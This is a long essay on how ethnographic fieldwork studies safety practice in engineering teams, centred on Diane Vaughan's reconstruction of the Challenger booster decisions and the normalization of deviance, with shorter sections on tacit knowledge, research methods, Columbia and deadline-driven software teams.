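# What fieldwork inside engineering teams shows about safety practice

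## How researchers study engineers at work

Fieldwork on engineering safety is the study of how engineers deal with danger in their everyday work. These engineers build things that can kill people or do other serious harm, such as rocket boosters, safety-critical software, self-driving cars and, more recently, AI systems. Fieldworkers examine meetings, memos, habits and conversations to learn how the people in charge of a booster, for example, came to think it was safe. Since the 1980s they have repeatedly asked where practice departs from written procedure, what safety knowledge nobody writes down, and how deadlines affect judgement.

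The main method is ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time with a group, observing its members and asking questions, to learn how they understand their own work. It began as a way of studying foreign cultures, and Dittrich, Sharp and de Souza (2024), in *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts*, trace its use on software teams back more than 25 years. They ask new researchers to set aside, for the time being, their ideas about how the work should be done. One team in their examples had no documents describing the overall structure of its software and did not want any, which looks negligent by textbook standards. Follow-up interviews on other projects provided a reason. Where such documents exist, architects and developers may stop talking to each other, and the architects then lose track of what the developers are changing. That reason may not justify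 going without the documents, but a researcher working from a checklist would have missed it.

### Joining a team

Researchers usually gain access through a gatekeeper, a project manager or team lead whom the others trust and who is willing to make introductions. The next step is legal paperwork, which normally includes a non-disclosure agreement. Most agreements between companies and universities also give the company a chance to review publications. The researcher then needs a role on the team. Companies are often unhappy about outsiders changing their code, and some code is too difficult for an outsider to work on anyway. At one firm that made software for simulating water systems, where the job took doctoral-level mathematics, the fieldworker helped by documenting how the software was structured. Other researchers only observe the team.

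The most involved researchers join the team they study. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students took jobs in a university's security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions. They worked regular shifts and closed alerts like everyone else for 14 months, and they credit this with earning the team's trust.

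A researcher who cannot do the job can shadow someone who does. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, studied nurses giving out medication on six wards in two Australian hospitals. The team first mapped the official steps from policy documents and training sessions. A researcher then followed nurses through their shifts, for up to nine hours and twenty minutes at a stretch, noted each departure from the map and asked the nurse about it. This procedure would carry over easily to an engineering firm. When a team works remotely, the shadowing has to be remote too. The fieldworkers in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) followed security analysts through video meetings, shared screens and text messages.

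Most of what researchers collect is field notes. Dittrich and colleagues advise splitting the page, with what people said and did on one side and the researcher's guesses about it on the other, because the two become hard to tell apart within days. Short conversations in a corridor or before a meeting help researchers learn why people acted as they did. For *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), researchers observed two British operations rooms, then interviewed controllers to check their understanding of what they had seen. Researchers who stay too long risk "going native", which means the team's habits come to seem so natural that they stop asking about them. The usual remedy is to talk regularly with colleagues outside the project.

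Careful ethnographers show their account to the people in it before publishing, a step called member checking. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes sending her manuscript on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to the NASA and contractor staff she had interviewed. They sent back mostly small factual corrections. The one real objection came from Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who had argued hardest against the launch: "You make us sound like puppets." He objected to an explanation in which culture and history left him little room to act. Member checking is good at catching errors of fact, but it cannot settle a dispute of that kind.

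### Some terms

Researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, the job as procedures and managers describe it, from *work as done*, the job as people carry it out. In textbook pair programming, for example, two programmers share one task, one as driver and the other as navigator. Real pairs rarely stick to these roles and pass the work back and forth as it develops. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s and warns against assuming that the procedure is right and the practice wrong. People usually write procedures in advance and away from the work, for conditions that then change. A gap between procedure and practice is therefore almost inevitable, and finding one is not enough to show whether the work is dangerous.

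A *workaround* is an unofficial way of getting a task done when the official way is slow, unworkable or unavailable. Some hospitals require nurses to scan the bar code on a patient's wristband before giving a drug, but nurses sometimes scan a copy of the code on a sticker or a sheet of paper instead. People also work around reporting systems, which should concern anyone who relies on incident counts. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review, includes a study of nurses who avoided the duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error.

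A *waiver* is an authorised and recorded exception to a rule, so it is not a workaround, though it can still be a bad idea. In 1985, after serious damage to the seals in the shuttle's boosters, NASA managers imposed a constraint on further launches. The booster project manager then waived it before each remaining flight up to Challenger, signing a document each time after an extra engineering review. Vaughan found that the commission investigating the accident took "waive" to mean "ignore", and so mistook compliance for rule-breaking.

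*Schedule pressure* is the effect of deadlines and launch dates on what people check, report or postpone. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) describes an interviewee who had devised a new method of hazard analysis, a structured way of working out how a system could fail, and had tried it at a company. The company liked the thinking but found the method too complicated for the team's timeline. Nobody in this account ordered anyone to skip a safety step. This seems to be common, so a researcher who looks only for orders to cut corners will often find nothing. An engineer told the Challenger investigators that "no one has to tell you that schedule is important" when you can see people working nights and weekends.

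### The laser that nobody could build from the instructions

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but have not put into words or numbers, and sometimes cannot. The classic example comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he was looking for a master's thesis topic in the laboratories of the University of Essex in 1970 when he found a group trying to copy a new type of laser.

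*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines how British laboratories learned to build a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. The laser ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half of that. It was neither large nor especially expensive, and someone who had made one before could build the simple version in a few days. By the summer of 1971, Collins had located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. None of the scientists he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with unpublished papers and internal reports. The laboratories that got a laser working had learned how through visits, telephone calls or people who changed jobs.

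Visits often failed as well, because the people who had a working laser did not know which parts of it mattered. One laser turned out to depend on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant. The source laboratory also supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which one laboratory found impossible. But another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

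Part of this was secrecy. Laboratories competed, and some answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A later paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), separates tricks that people deliberately hide from other kinds of unwritten knowledge, including things the expert does not think to mention and things the expert does without realising that they matter. Collins's second case concerns how long a vibrating sapphire crystal takes to fall silent. For about twenty years, a Moscow group reported figures that no Western laboratory could match. A Glasgow team matched them in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Russian colleague. The team had mostly learned patience from him, as he would go on adjusting the apparatus for days before he believed a number.

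Safety researchers have difficulty studying knowledge that experts do not know they have, because engineers cannot write it into a procedure or describe it to an interviewer.

### How close the evidence gets

The evidence on engineering teams can be ranked roughly by how close an independent researcher got to the work.

The first method is participant observation, in which the researcher may or may not hold a job on the team. The best argument for it comes from the hospital study, where some nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers had routinely seen on the wards. A researcher relying on interviews alone would have recorded only the denial. But the method's breadth is limited. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that they know only one site, and contrast that depth with studies of many sites that have little to check people's statements against. An observer also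 sees only what happens during the months of the visit, and people may behave better when watched.

In historical ethnography, researchers reconstruct a group's working culture from its documents, testimony and later interviews. Vaughan had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, plus transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. With such records, a researcher can trace how an engineering judgement changed over most of a decade, which no visiting observer could do. But anything nobody recorded is lost, and the researcher has to learn the insiders' language from documents.

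Interview studies rely on what practitioners say about their work. They can cover a dozen companies in the time an ethnographer takes to settle into one, and they are good for learning people's reasons and opinions. But people leave out what they think is too ordinary to mention or suspect is not allowed, and Dittrich and colleagues point out that these unmentioned practices may be what makes the work possible.

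Surveys reach even further and can show how common something is, but only if the researcher already knows what to ask and whom. When Collins sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, it identified only three of the seven laboratories he had already found by asking each laboratory who else was building the laser.

Insider testimony, from current or former employees, ranks this low because no outsider has checked it and because people who decide to speak are unlikely to be typical. But employees are closer to the work than any researcher, and they can describe things that other methods miss. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), a first-person account of a workaround built around a generative AI system, argues that this is true of the work it takes to get something past a hierarchy.

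Company reports rank last because they are poor evidence of how work is actually done. Debono and colleagues remark that workarounds almost never appear in official documents. The reports do provide a dated record of what an organisation has promised and which tests it says it ran, and outsiders can hold it to that record. This ranking applies only to reports that a company writes for the public, not to the memos its engineers write to one another. Vaughan's whole reconstruction is based on internal documents of that kind.

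### Comparing unlike cases

Booster engineers and machine-learning teams have little in common on the surface, so comparing them takes some discipline. Vaughan's *Analogy, Cases, and Comparative Social Organization* compares cases that differ even more: a drugstore chain that defrauded Ohio's welfare department, couples who were breaking up, and NASA.

Her rule is to explain each case in its own terms before comparing it with others. Ideas from earlier cases may help to sort the material at the start, but only loosely, because choosing a case means guessing what it is an example of. Once the researcher can explain the case on its own, she looks for similarities and differences between it and the others. The differences matter as much as the similarities because they show where a theory needs changing.

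Diane Vaughan insisted on studying a case on its own before comparing it with others, and her work on Challenger shows why. She chose Challenger as an example of organisational misconduct, but in the thirteenth month of work she examined the three actions most disputed as rule violations and found that all three had followed NASA's rules. If she had started by comparing NASA with the drugstore chain she had studied earlier, she might well have kept her mistaken view. Researchers face the same temptation to compare too early with newer cases, because almost any company with a launch date looks a bit like NASA from outside.

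### What weakens the evidence

Fieldwork usually covers few sites. An ethnography of one team cannot show what percentage of teams behave the same way, and ethnographers generally admit this. But it can produce an explanation, such as why people stop reporting a fault, that other researchers can then test elsewhere.

Organisations also control which researchers can study them. Martelaro and colleagues sought half-hour conversations with people who work on AI and other complex systems about how they think about hazards. They approached 37 people through personal connections and referrals, and had spoken to eight by the time they published. Two of the eight had asked to see the questions beforehand to be sure they had approval to talk. Busy schedules explain some of the low participation, but the researchers suspect that the subject also put people off, because describing a known risk may create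 a legal liability. The eight are probably not a representative sample of the 37. Companies with more to hide are presumably harder to study, which would make published accounts of safety practice too favourable. Access is even more difficult for outsiders at frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

Disasters can open records that are otherwise closed. Vaughan could work as she did only because seven people had died and a presidential commission therefore had the power to demand every document on the boosters. Hollnagel complains that organisations must explain how work was done when something goes wrong but hardly ever do so when it goes right. This leaves researchers short of comparison cases. If engineers at NASA accepted small faults before an accident, it would help a great deal to know how many teams accept small faults and never have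 an accident, but the records of uneventful projects are mostly closed or thrown away.

Hindsight can also distort research on engineers' decisions. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the night before the Challenger launch. The commission called the seven who had opposed launching to testify, but none of those who had favoured it, so the hearings made the decision look simpler than it had been. Vaughan at first repeated the commission's errors because she had treated its summary volume as data. She corrected them by reconstructing the decisions in the order people had made them, using only what they knew at the time. A researcher who observes a team before anything has gone wrong avoids this problem, but cannot tell which of the day's small departures from procedure will matter.

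## Booster engineers at NASA before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the technical cause, which nobody seriously disputes, to a joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals failed and hot gas escaped. Seals of the same kind had been coming back from flights with burn damage since 1981. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, knew this and kept flying, and people have argued ever since about why.

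The Commission mostly blamed managers who failed to act on warnings and kept bad news from their superiors. Diane Vaughan started with much the same view but later rejected it. In her account, engineers and managers together gradually came to accept as normal what they had first treated as a warning. She named this process the *normalization of deviance*.

### A joint that opened

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, ran around each joint between cases to seal it. They were a little over a quarter of an inch thick, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure would push the primary ring into the gap, and the secondary ring was a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

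The first problem appeared in a 1977 pressure test. Thiokol's engineers had calculated that the joint would close as the pressure rose, but it opened. If it opened far enough, the secondary ring would lose contact with the metal and no longer work as a backup. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, objected strongly. NASA and Thiokol kept the basic design but agreed to use larger rings and thicker shims to tighten the joint.

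By 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not count on the secondary ring once the joint had opened. That December they reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", the category for parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required the shuttle's systems to survive a single failure, so headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two NASA officials said in interviews that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. The official who signed it denied any connection to the launch.

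The new category did not change what people believed, and it was more cautious than the views of those who had approved it. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme when the waiver was approved, told the Commission that he had still expected both seals to work unless the parts fit together badly. Thiokol's engineers thought much the same.

### How Vaughan reconstructed the decisions

The archive that made Vaughan's study possible was almost too much to handle. She began by coding the interviews by topic, as she had in earlier work, but gave up after a month because the coding alone would have taken a year or more. It would also have separated people's statements from the decisions they were describing. By then she had dropped her first hypothesis, deliberate rule-breaking, and needed to follow those decisions in the order they were made.

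She therefore reconstructed the history of the boosters from 1977 onwards, one decision at a time. For each decision, she identified who took part and compared what they later told investigators with the documents they produced at the time. She obtained the engineers' risk assessments for every launch under the Freedom of Information Act. She put off interviewing the five most important NASA managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask them questions that the Commission had not.

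The delay made these men's accounts less reliable. By 1992 they had been publicly blamed for the accident for six years, and they had strong reason to prefer an explanation in which nobody had done anything wrong. Vaughan's case is strongest where it relies on documents written before the accident, and weaker where it relies on what managers remembered about their motives.

### From warning to acceptable risk

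Vaughan found a five-step sequence that repeated from launch to launch. It began when engineers treated damage as a sign of danger, and it ended when the damage, after their analysis, was reclassified as an "acceptable risk".

The first damage in flight came in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, when hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight. The tenth mission, in February 1984, is a more useful example because the Commission published much of the paperwork. Inspectors afterward found erosion on two primary rings, one of which had a charred patch about an inch long and up to 0.050 inches deep. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. Keith Coates of Marshall read the contractor's explanation and called its plans for dealing with the erosion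 "very weak".

Thiokol's engineers believed that hot gas was getting through holes in the putty and striking the O-ring in a narrow jet. They calculated that the jet could erode the ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, well above the pressure in a burning motor. Because the ring could survive more damage than the predicted worst case, Marshall recorded in March that the erosion was not a constraint on future launches. On 30 March, officials at the top review approved the next mission while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

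The margin between the predicted worst case and the tested limit was 0.005 inches, or about five per cent. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, gave the Commission a more reassuring comparison. A ring had also sealed with 0.125 inches missing, and the worst damage to this type of joint in flight was the 0.053 inches from 1981, so he put the margin at a factor of two and a half. His questioner pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on the smaller margin.

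Either way, the engineers now had a standard for how much damage was tolerable in a part they had never meant to be damaged. The standard also became a precedent when, a year later, a chart for the top review cited the 1984 decision as part of the justification for flying with further damage. Vaughan calls this the *production of culture*, meaning that the group's own decisions built up a shared belief that erosion was safe. It is one of three parts of her explanation.

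The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. According to a 1981 NASA document, some risk remained after engineers had done everything they could to make a part safe, and they had to decide formally whether to accept it. To insiders, the phrase meant that somebody had followed this procedure. This clears up a misunderstanding about the phrase but only partly answers Feynman, who mainly objected to treating a safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe too. Vaughan replies that engineers also relied on analysis and tests.

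The analysis did not hold up well. On a booster from an April 1985 flight, the primary ring in the nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the secondary ring had eroded too. Mulloy explained that the maximum applied only to rings that had sealed, and this one never had. The engineers blamed the leak check, a test in which they pumped air between the two rings after assembly. At low pressure, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so they raised the pressure.

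The stronger check also blew holes in the putty, and the holes let in the jets of gas. The Commission found damage in the nozzle joints on 12 per cent of flights at first, 56 per cent after an earlier increase in pressure, and 88 per cent after this one. Witnesses from both NASA and Thiokol said they had known that the holes could contribute to erosion. They accepted more burning because they wanted to be sure that the rings were sealing.

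Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why anyone still trusted the analysis for the field joints when it had gone so wrong for the nozzle. The field joints were the type that later failed on Challenger. Mulloy answered that they already had the stronger leak check. Engineers gave specific technical reasons like this each time, and someone attending only one review might well have found the reason convincing.

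### Constraints and waivers

The April 1985 damage led Mulloy and the problem assessment committee at Marshall to impose the launch constraint, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. Vaughan counts these waivers as compliance because each one followed an extra review. Mulloy had described the procedure to the Commission in much the same way, saying that at each review they checked whether the latest damage was within their experience and whether the earlier tests still applied.

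Under Marshall's stricter written definition, from 1980, an open problem of this kind remained a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had enough reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Nobody could have concluded that about O-ring erosion in late 1985, when most flights had it. In practice, the engineers were asking whether the damage would be worse than before.

A waiver can properly cover a gap like that if the right people know about it, but the Commission's case that they did not know is stronger than Vaughan allows. NASA's reporting requirements obliged Marshall to report launch constraints one level up, to the shuttle programme office at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, and Marshall did not. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any briefing document for the flight readiness reviews, and the programme manager in Houston had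 not heard of either. At the Commission's hearing of 2 May 1986, an investigator described a handwritten note on the problem report indicating that the project manager could lift the constraint. Vaughan's 2004 article does not discuss the reporting requirement. If the Commission read it correctly, her statement that "rules were not violated" is too strong, even though she was right about what a waiver was.

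In December 1985, Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memo asking for the O-ring problem to be closed in the tracking system, although he belonged to a task force that was still trying to fix it. When the Commission's chairman asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Russell understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but staff who ran the system recorded the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy said the constraint did not come up as an open item in the readiness review because of this mistaken closure.

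### Two pages and ten minutes

Before each launch, the boosters went through a four-tier flight readiness review, which began with the contractor and moved up through Marshall and Houston to NASA headquarters. At the lowest tier, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for whole days. Vaughan found that by the top tier, the material was down to two pages and took ten minutes to present.

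The January 1985 flight was the coldest launch so far, with the O-rings at 53°F, and the damage was worse than usual. Hot gas had blown past primary rings and left soot behind them, and for the first time heat had affected a secondary ring. Thiokol's engineers concluded that low temperature had made the leak more likely. Their analysis filled 18 pages at an intermediate review. The Commission found that by the top review on 21 February 1985, it had become a single chart that did not mention temperature. The chart listed redundancy as one reason the risk was acceptable, more than two years after NASA had officially stopped treating the secondary ring as a reliable backup.

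Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*. An organisation's division of labour and its reporting can hide how serious a problem is without anyone concealing it. Senior officials knew that the O-rings had been eroding, but the contradictory data and the engineers' doubts were lost as information passed up to them. NASA's safety staff had the same difficulty because they depended on engineers to tell them what was serious. Outside regulators were more independent but inspected only occasionally. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager in Houston, told the Commission that the booster project had stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the anomaly reports that would have come to his office.

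The warnings were also hard to interpret. Engineers might find a damaged ring after several flights without damage, or have an explanation for the damage that seemed unlikely to apply again. Once damage became frequent, it looked routine. Over 700 shuttle parts were in the same criticality category as the booster joint, so a reviewer could not tell from the category alone that the joint deserved special attention.

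The Commission suspected something closer to concealment, and complained of Marshall's "propensity" to contain serious problems and resolve them internally. A briefing on 19 August 1985 counts against this as a full explanation. Marshall and Thiokol gave headquarters a detailed account of every previous case of O-ring erosion, recommended faster work on a solution, and concluded that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. Headquarters did not ground the shuttle, though the Commission later judged that the history in the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. The senior officials who attended had therefore been told about the erosion, although the briefing's conclusions left out cold weather.

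### Why nobody needed an order

Vaughan explains the engineers' continued acceptance of the risk partly by what she calls the *culture of production*. Congress and the White House had cut the shuttle's budget at the start of the programme and made efficiency the measure of success. NASA's leaders responded by speeding up the launch schedule and watching costs. The engineers had learned in training and in earlier jobs to expect tight budgets and deadlines, so they mostly did not experience this as outside pressure. They took it for granted that a good design was a compromise between safety, cost and schedule.

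In Vaughan's interviews, the chief engineer of the booster project remembered that nobody was saying the vehicle was totally unsafe. Redesigning a part took money and time, so anyone proposing it needed a strong technical case. A booster manager told her that he had spent far more time each day on parachutes than on the joints. His hours were limited, and the parachutes were already costing money. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost an expensive piece of equipment, whereas an eroded O-ring had no serious economic consequences. He did not describe anyone telling him to neglect the joint.

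The schedule also took up time that people might have spent thinking about the problem. Another booster manager recalled that they had trouble keeping the paperwork straight as the launch rate increased, and that the whole system "was about to come down under its own weight". At Thiokol, the O-ring task force had only eight to ten committed engineers. Robert Ebeling, who managed the final assembly of the motors, opened his October 1985 progress report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays to the work. He later told fellow task force members that the company should ship no more motors until they had fixed the joint. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

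Vaughan argues persuasively that NASA managers did not put the schedule above everything else. NASA often postponed launches. Challenger's last flight had already slipped three times, and the flight before it seven times. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves once caused a two-month delay. An engineer with an accepted technical reason could therefore stop a launch. But getting a worry accepted as a technical reason was difficult, and the engineers failed to do so on the night before Challenger's last launch.

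### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. They had less than an hour to prepare 14 charts for a telephone conference with NASA. Thirty-four people joined the call from Utah, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be at 27 to 29°F by launch time, and recommended waiting until the rings reached 53°F.

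Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, had the most direct reason to worry. He had inspected the boosters from the cold flight a year earlier and seen that escaping gas had turned the grease between the O-rings "jet black" along an 80-degree arc of the joint in one booster and a 110-degree arc in the other. Someone on the call objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly, who had seen the evidence from both flights, knew that the soot from the warmer one was less black and covered less of the joint. He took this to mean that cold made the leak much worse.

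NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He told the Commission that he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness". In *Telecon Meeting*, his later account, he recalls that he was asked several times, and that Thiokol's general manager gave him a scolding look when he answered that he had been trying to get more data since October.

The engineers' knowledge was at least partly tacit. Boisjoly had learned what a bad leak looked like by handling the hardware, and had no accepted way to derive a launch limit from the colour of grease. The engineers also knew which of the reassuring tests to discount. Some test motors had fired at 47 to 52°F without a leak, but technicians had first repaired the holes in their putty by hand. Another test showed no leakage at 30°F, but it used a solid block of metal that could not open as a real joint did. On a chart, each of these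 looked like evidence that cold was harmless. The laser builders Harry Collins studied had failed for a similar reason, as they could not tell from written sources which details mattered.

But the engineers were not without numbers. In a bench test the previous year, Thiokol had compressed a piece of O-ring and then pulled the metal away slightly to see how quickly the rubber followed:

| Temperature | What the O-ring did |
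|---|---|
| 100°F | stayed in contact with the metal |
| 75°F | lost contact for 2.4 seconds |
| 50°F | had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended |

In flight, the rings had to seal within a fraction of a second. The charts that night included preliminary data on the rubber's ability to do this. The data suggested that cold was dangerous but did not show what temperature was too cold for a real joint. The proposed limit of 53°F was the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown, and the rings had leaked on that flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, based on an interview with Vaughan forty years after the accident, attributes the outcome to the engineers not having enough data to persuade the managers that flying was unsafe.

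Better data were already on file. The managers compared temperatures only for flights that had suffered O-ring damage, and saw no pattern. The Commission later added the flights without damage and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, against three out of twenty at 66°F or above. This comparison needed no special feel for the hardware, but nobody made it in time, so at least some of what was missing from the discussion was knowledge that could have been written down. NASA's demand for numbers was reasonable in itself, but the managers' decision to launch without them is harder to defend.

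George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy argued that the data were inconclusive. Thiokol then asked for five minutes in private, but muted the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, showed the managers a sketch of the joint and the photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. The general manager, Jerry Mason, told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then agreed to recommend a launch.

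Lund's testimony to the Commission probably best shows how this happened. Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, they were trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they could not. He did not notice the reversal until several days later. Once he had accepted this new burden of proof, concerns that the engineers could not quantify did not count, because only a firm prediction of failure would have been enough.

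Mulloy also made a now-notorious remark at Kennedy, something like "when do you want me to launch, next April?" It is the closest the testimony comes to open schedule pressure. He told the Commission that he had been objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that he did not believe the remark had gone out over the telephone line. His explanation is plausible, but the schedule was still part of his reason for resisting the rule.

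When Thiokol came back on the line, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. At Kennedy, Thiokol's Allan McDonald had kept arguing for a delay while the line was muted, but the people in Utah had not heard him. The director of Marshall, who had not been on the call, testified that he would have objected to the launch had he known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. Vaughan's reconstruction of the evening surprised the participants when they read it years later. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had brought everyone together to review what had happened, so people knew only about events at their own site and what they had heard over the telephone.

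### Mistake or misconduct

The Commission's report is less crude than the popular story of managers who gambled with seven lives. Several of its findings concern defective reporting and a failure to understand the joint. But it also concluded that NASA had accepted increasing risk because it "got away with it last time", and that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarises the charge as being that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That phrase combines two very different accusations, that managers knowingly gambled and that they made a serious mistake by failing to recognise the hazard.

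Vaughan's best evidence that the launch decision was a mistake rather than misconduct is that the engineers who opposed it had written the earlier risk assessments themselves. The documents show engineers and managers agreeing to fly over most of the shuttle's history. She also shows that the Commission sometimes made the engineers' warnings sound more absolute than they were. Its chapter on the history of the joint opens by claiming that NASA's engineers had judged the design "unacceptable". The 1977 report by Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, applied that word to leaving the design unchanged and listed several improvements, some of which he later helped to carry out. The chapter does describe the report correctly a few pages later, though, and it quotes a 1979 memo, which Ray wrote for his superior to sign, calling Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable".

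Vaughan's treatment of Boisjoly's warning is less convincing. In July 1985, he wrote to Lund that a failure of the joint could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan points out that catastrophe was an official category in NASA's ranking of failures, and argues that readers there would have taken it as routine. That may explain why the warning had so little effect, but it does not show that Boisjoly meant it routinely. In the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight and called the policy of flying without fear of failure mistaken, which shows that at least one engineer had by then stopped regarding the damage as normal.

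This makes his later complaint that Vaughan had turned the engineers into "puppets" more than hurt pride. If culture had settled the decision, it would be hard to explain why Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald resisted it. Hardy had also said on the call that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so Lund could probably have stopped the launch by keeping to his original recommendation, and nothing in the history of the joint forced him to abandon it.

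Even so, some of Boisjoly's own testimony supports Vaughan. He told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing an engineer, so he saw no point in doing more once he had made his case. Another engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure". Both men stopped where their profession and employer had taught them to stop. Boisjoly was also not certain that the launch would end in disaster. He recalls telling colleagues the next morning that he hoped for a safe launch, but also hoped the seals would come back burned almost through so that someone with authority would finally stop the flights.

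The evidence supports Vaughan's explanation of the years before 1986 better than the Commission's. Her account of the final night is weaker, because a few people had a real choice and some of them had strong reasons to choose differently. The failure to report the launch constraint doesn't fit either explanation neatly. It seems to have broken a rule, but Mulloy described the constraint as something for his own level to handle, and people who have come to see a problem as routine are likely to think that way.

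### Columbia

Vaughan ended her 1996 book on the case by predicting that NASA would have another accident. She argued that the causes lay in the organisation, so new people in the same jobs would face the same pressures. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, sets out the parallels between the Columbia and Challenger accidents. The man who had managed the boosters at the time of Challenger sent her an email headed "Déjà Vu All Over Again!" About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered through the hole the foam had made and melted the wing's structure from inside. Foam had struck the shuttle on every previous mission, and NASA had repeatedly classed it as an acceptable risk.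 The day after the accident, the programme manager explained, "We were comfortable with it," as he held up a piece of foam the same size as the one that hit the wing.

Before Challenger, NASA's managers responded to the engineers' concerns by asking for data the engineers did not have. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for satellite pictures to judge the damage from a foam strike, and managers refused. The managers concluded, without adequate data, that the damage would only need repair after landing. NASA also had not done a proper hazard analysis of earlier foam strikes, whereas the O-ring engineers had at least calculated and tested a safety margin.

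The Columbia accident is strong evidence against the idea that a handful of bad managers caused NASA's trouble in 1986, because the pattern came back after most of the people had changed. It is a less independent test of Vaughan's theory. The official investigation reached conclusions close to hers, but she had testified before the investigation board, joined its staff and written a chapter of its report.

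## Software teams working to deadlines and safety standards

Software teams also work under deadlines, and several researchers have observed them without being prompted by an accident. Some of the closest observation was of teams building products unlikely to hurt anyone, such as an office printer and a tool for writing mobile phone applications. Safety-critical teams are harder for researchers to get access to, and the evidence on them relies more on interviews.

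### A printer in nine months

Perlow (1999), in *The Time Famine*, studied the 17-member software group of a large American company she calls Ditto. The group was writing the software for a colour laser printer. Ditto usually took three to five years to develop a product but allowed nine months for this one. The division was losing money, and one manager expected it to fold if the printer failed. Perlow was on site about four days a week for the whole nine months and shadowed every member of the group for at least half a day. On randomly chosen days, she also asked some of the 12 engineers to wear a watch that beeped every hour and write down what they had just been doing.

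The engineers spent close to 60 per cent of their time working alone, but three quarters of their uninterrupted stretches lasted an hour or less. One engineer arrived at 8 am on a Wednesday and didn't get his first long stretch of solitary work until 4.50 pm. The engineers judged 96 per cent of their work conversations helpful to someone but only 10 per cent urgent, so most of these interruptions could have waited.

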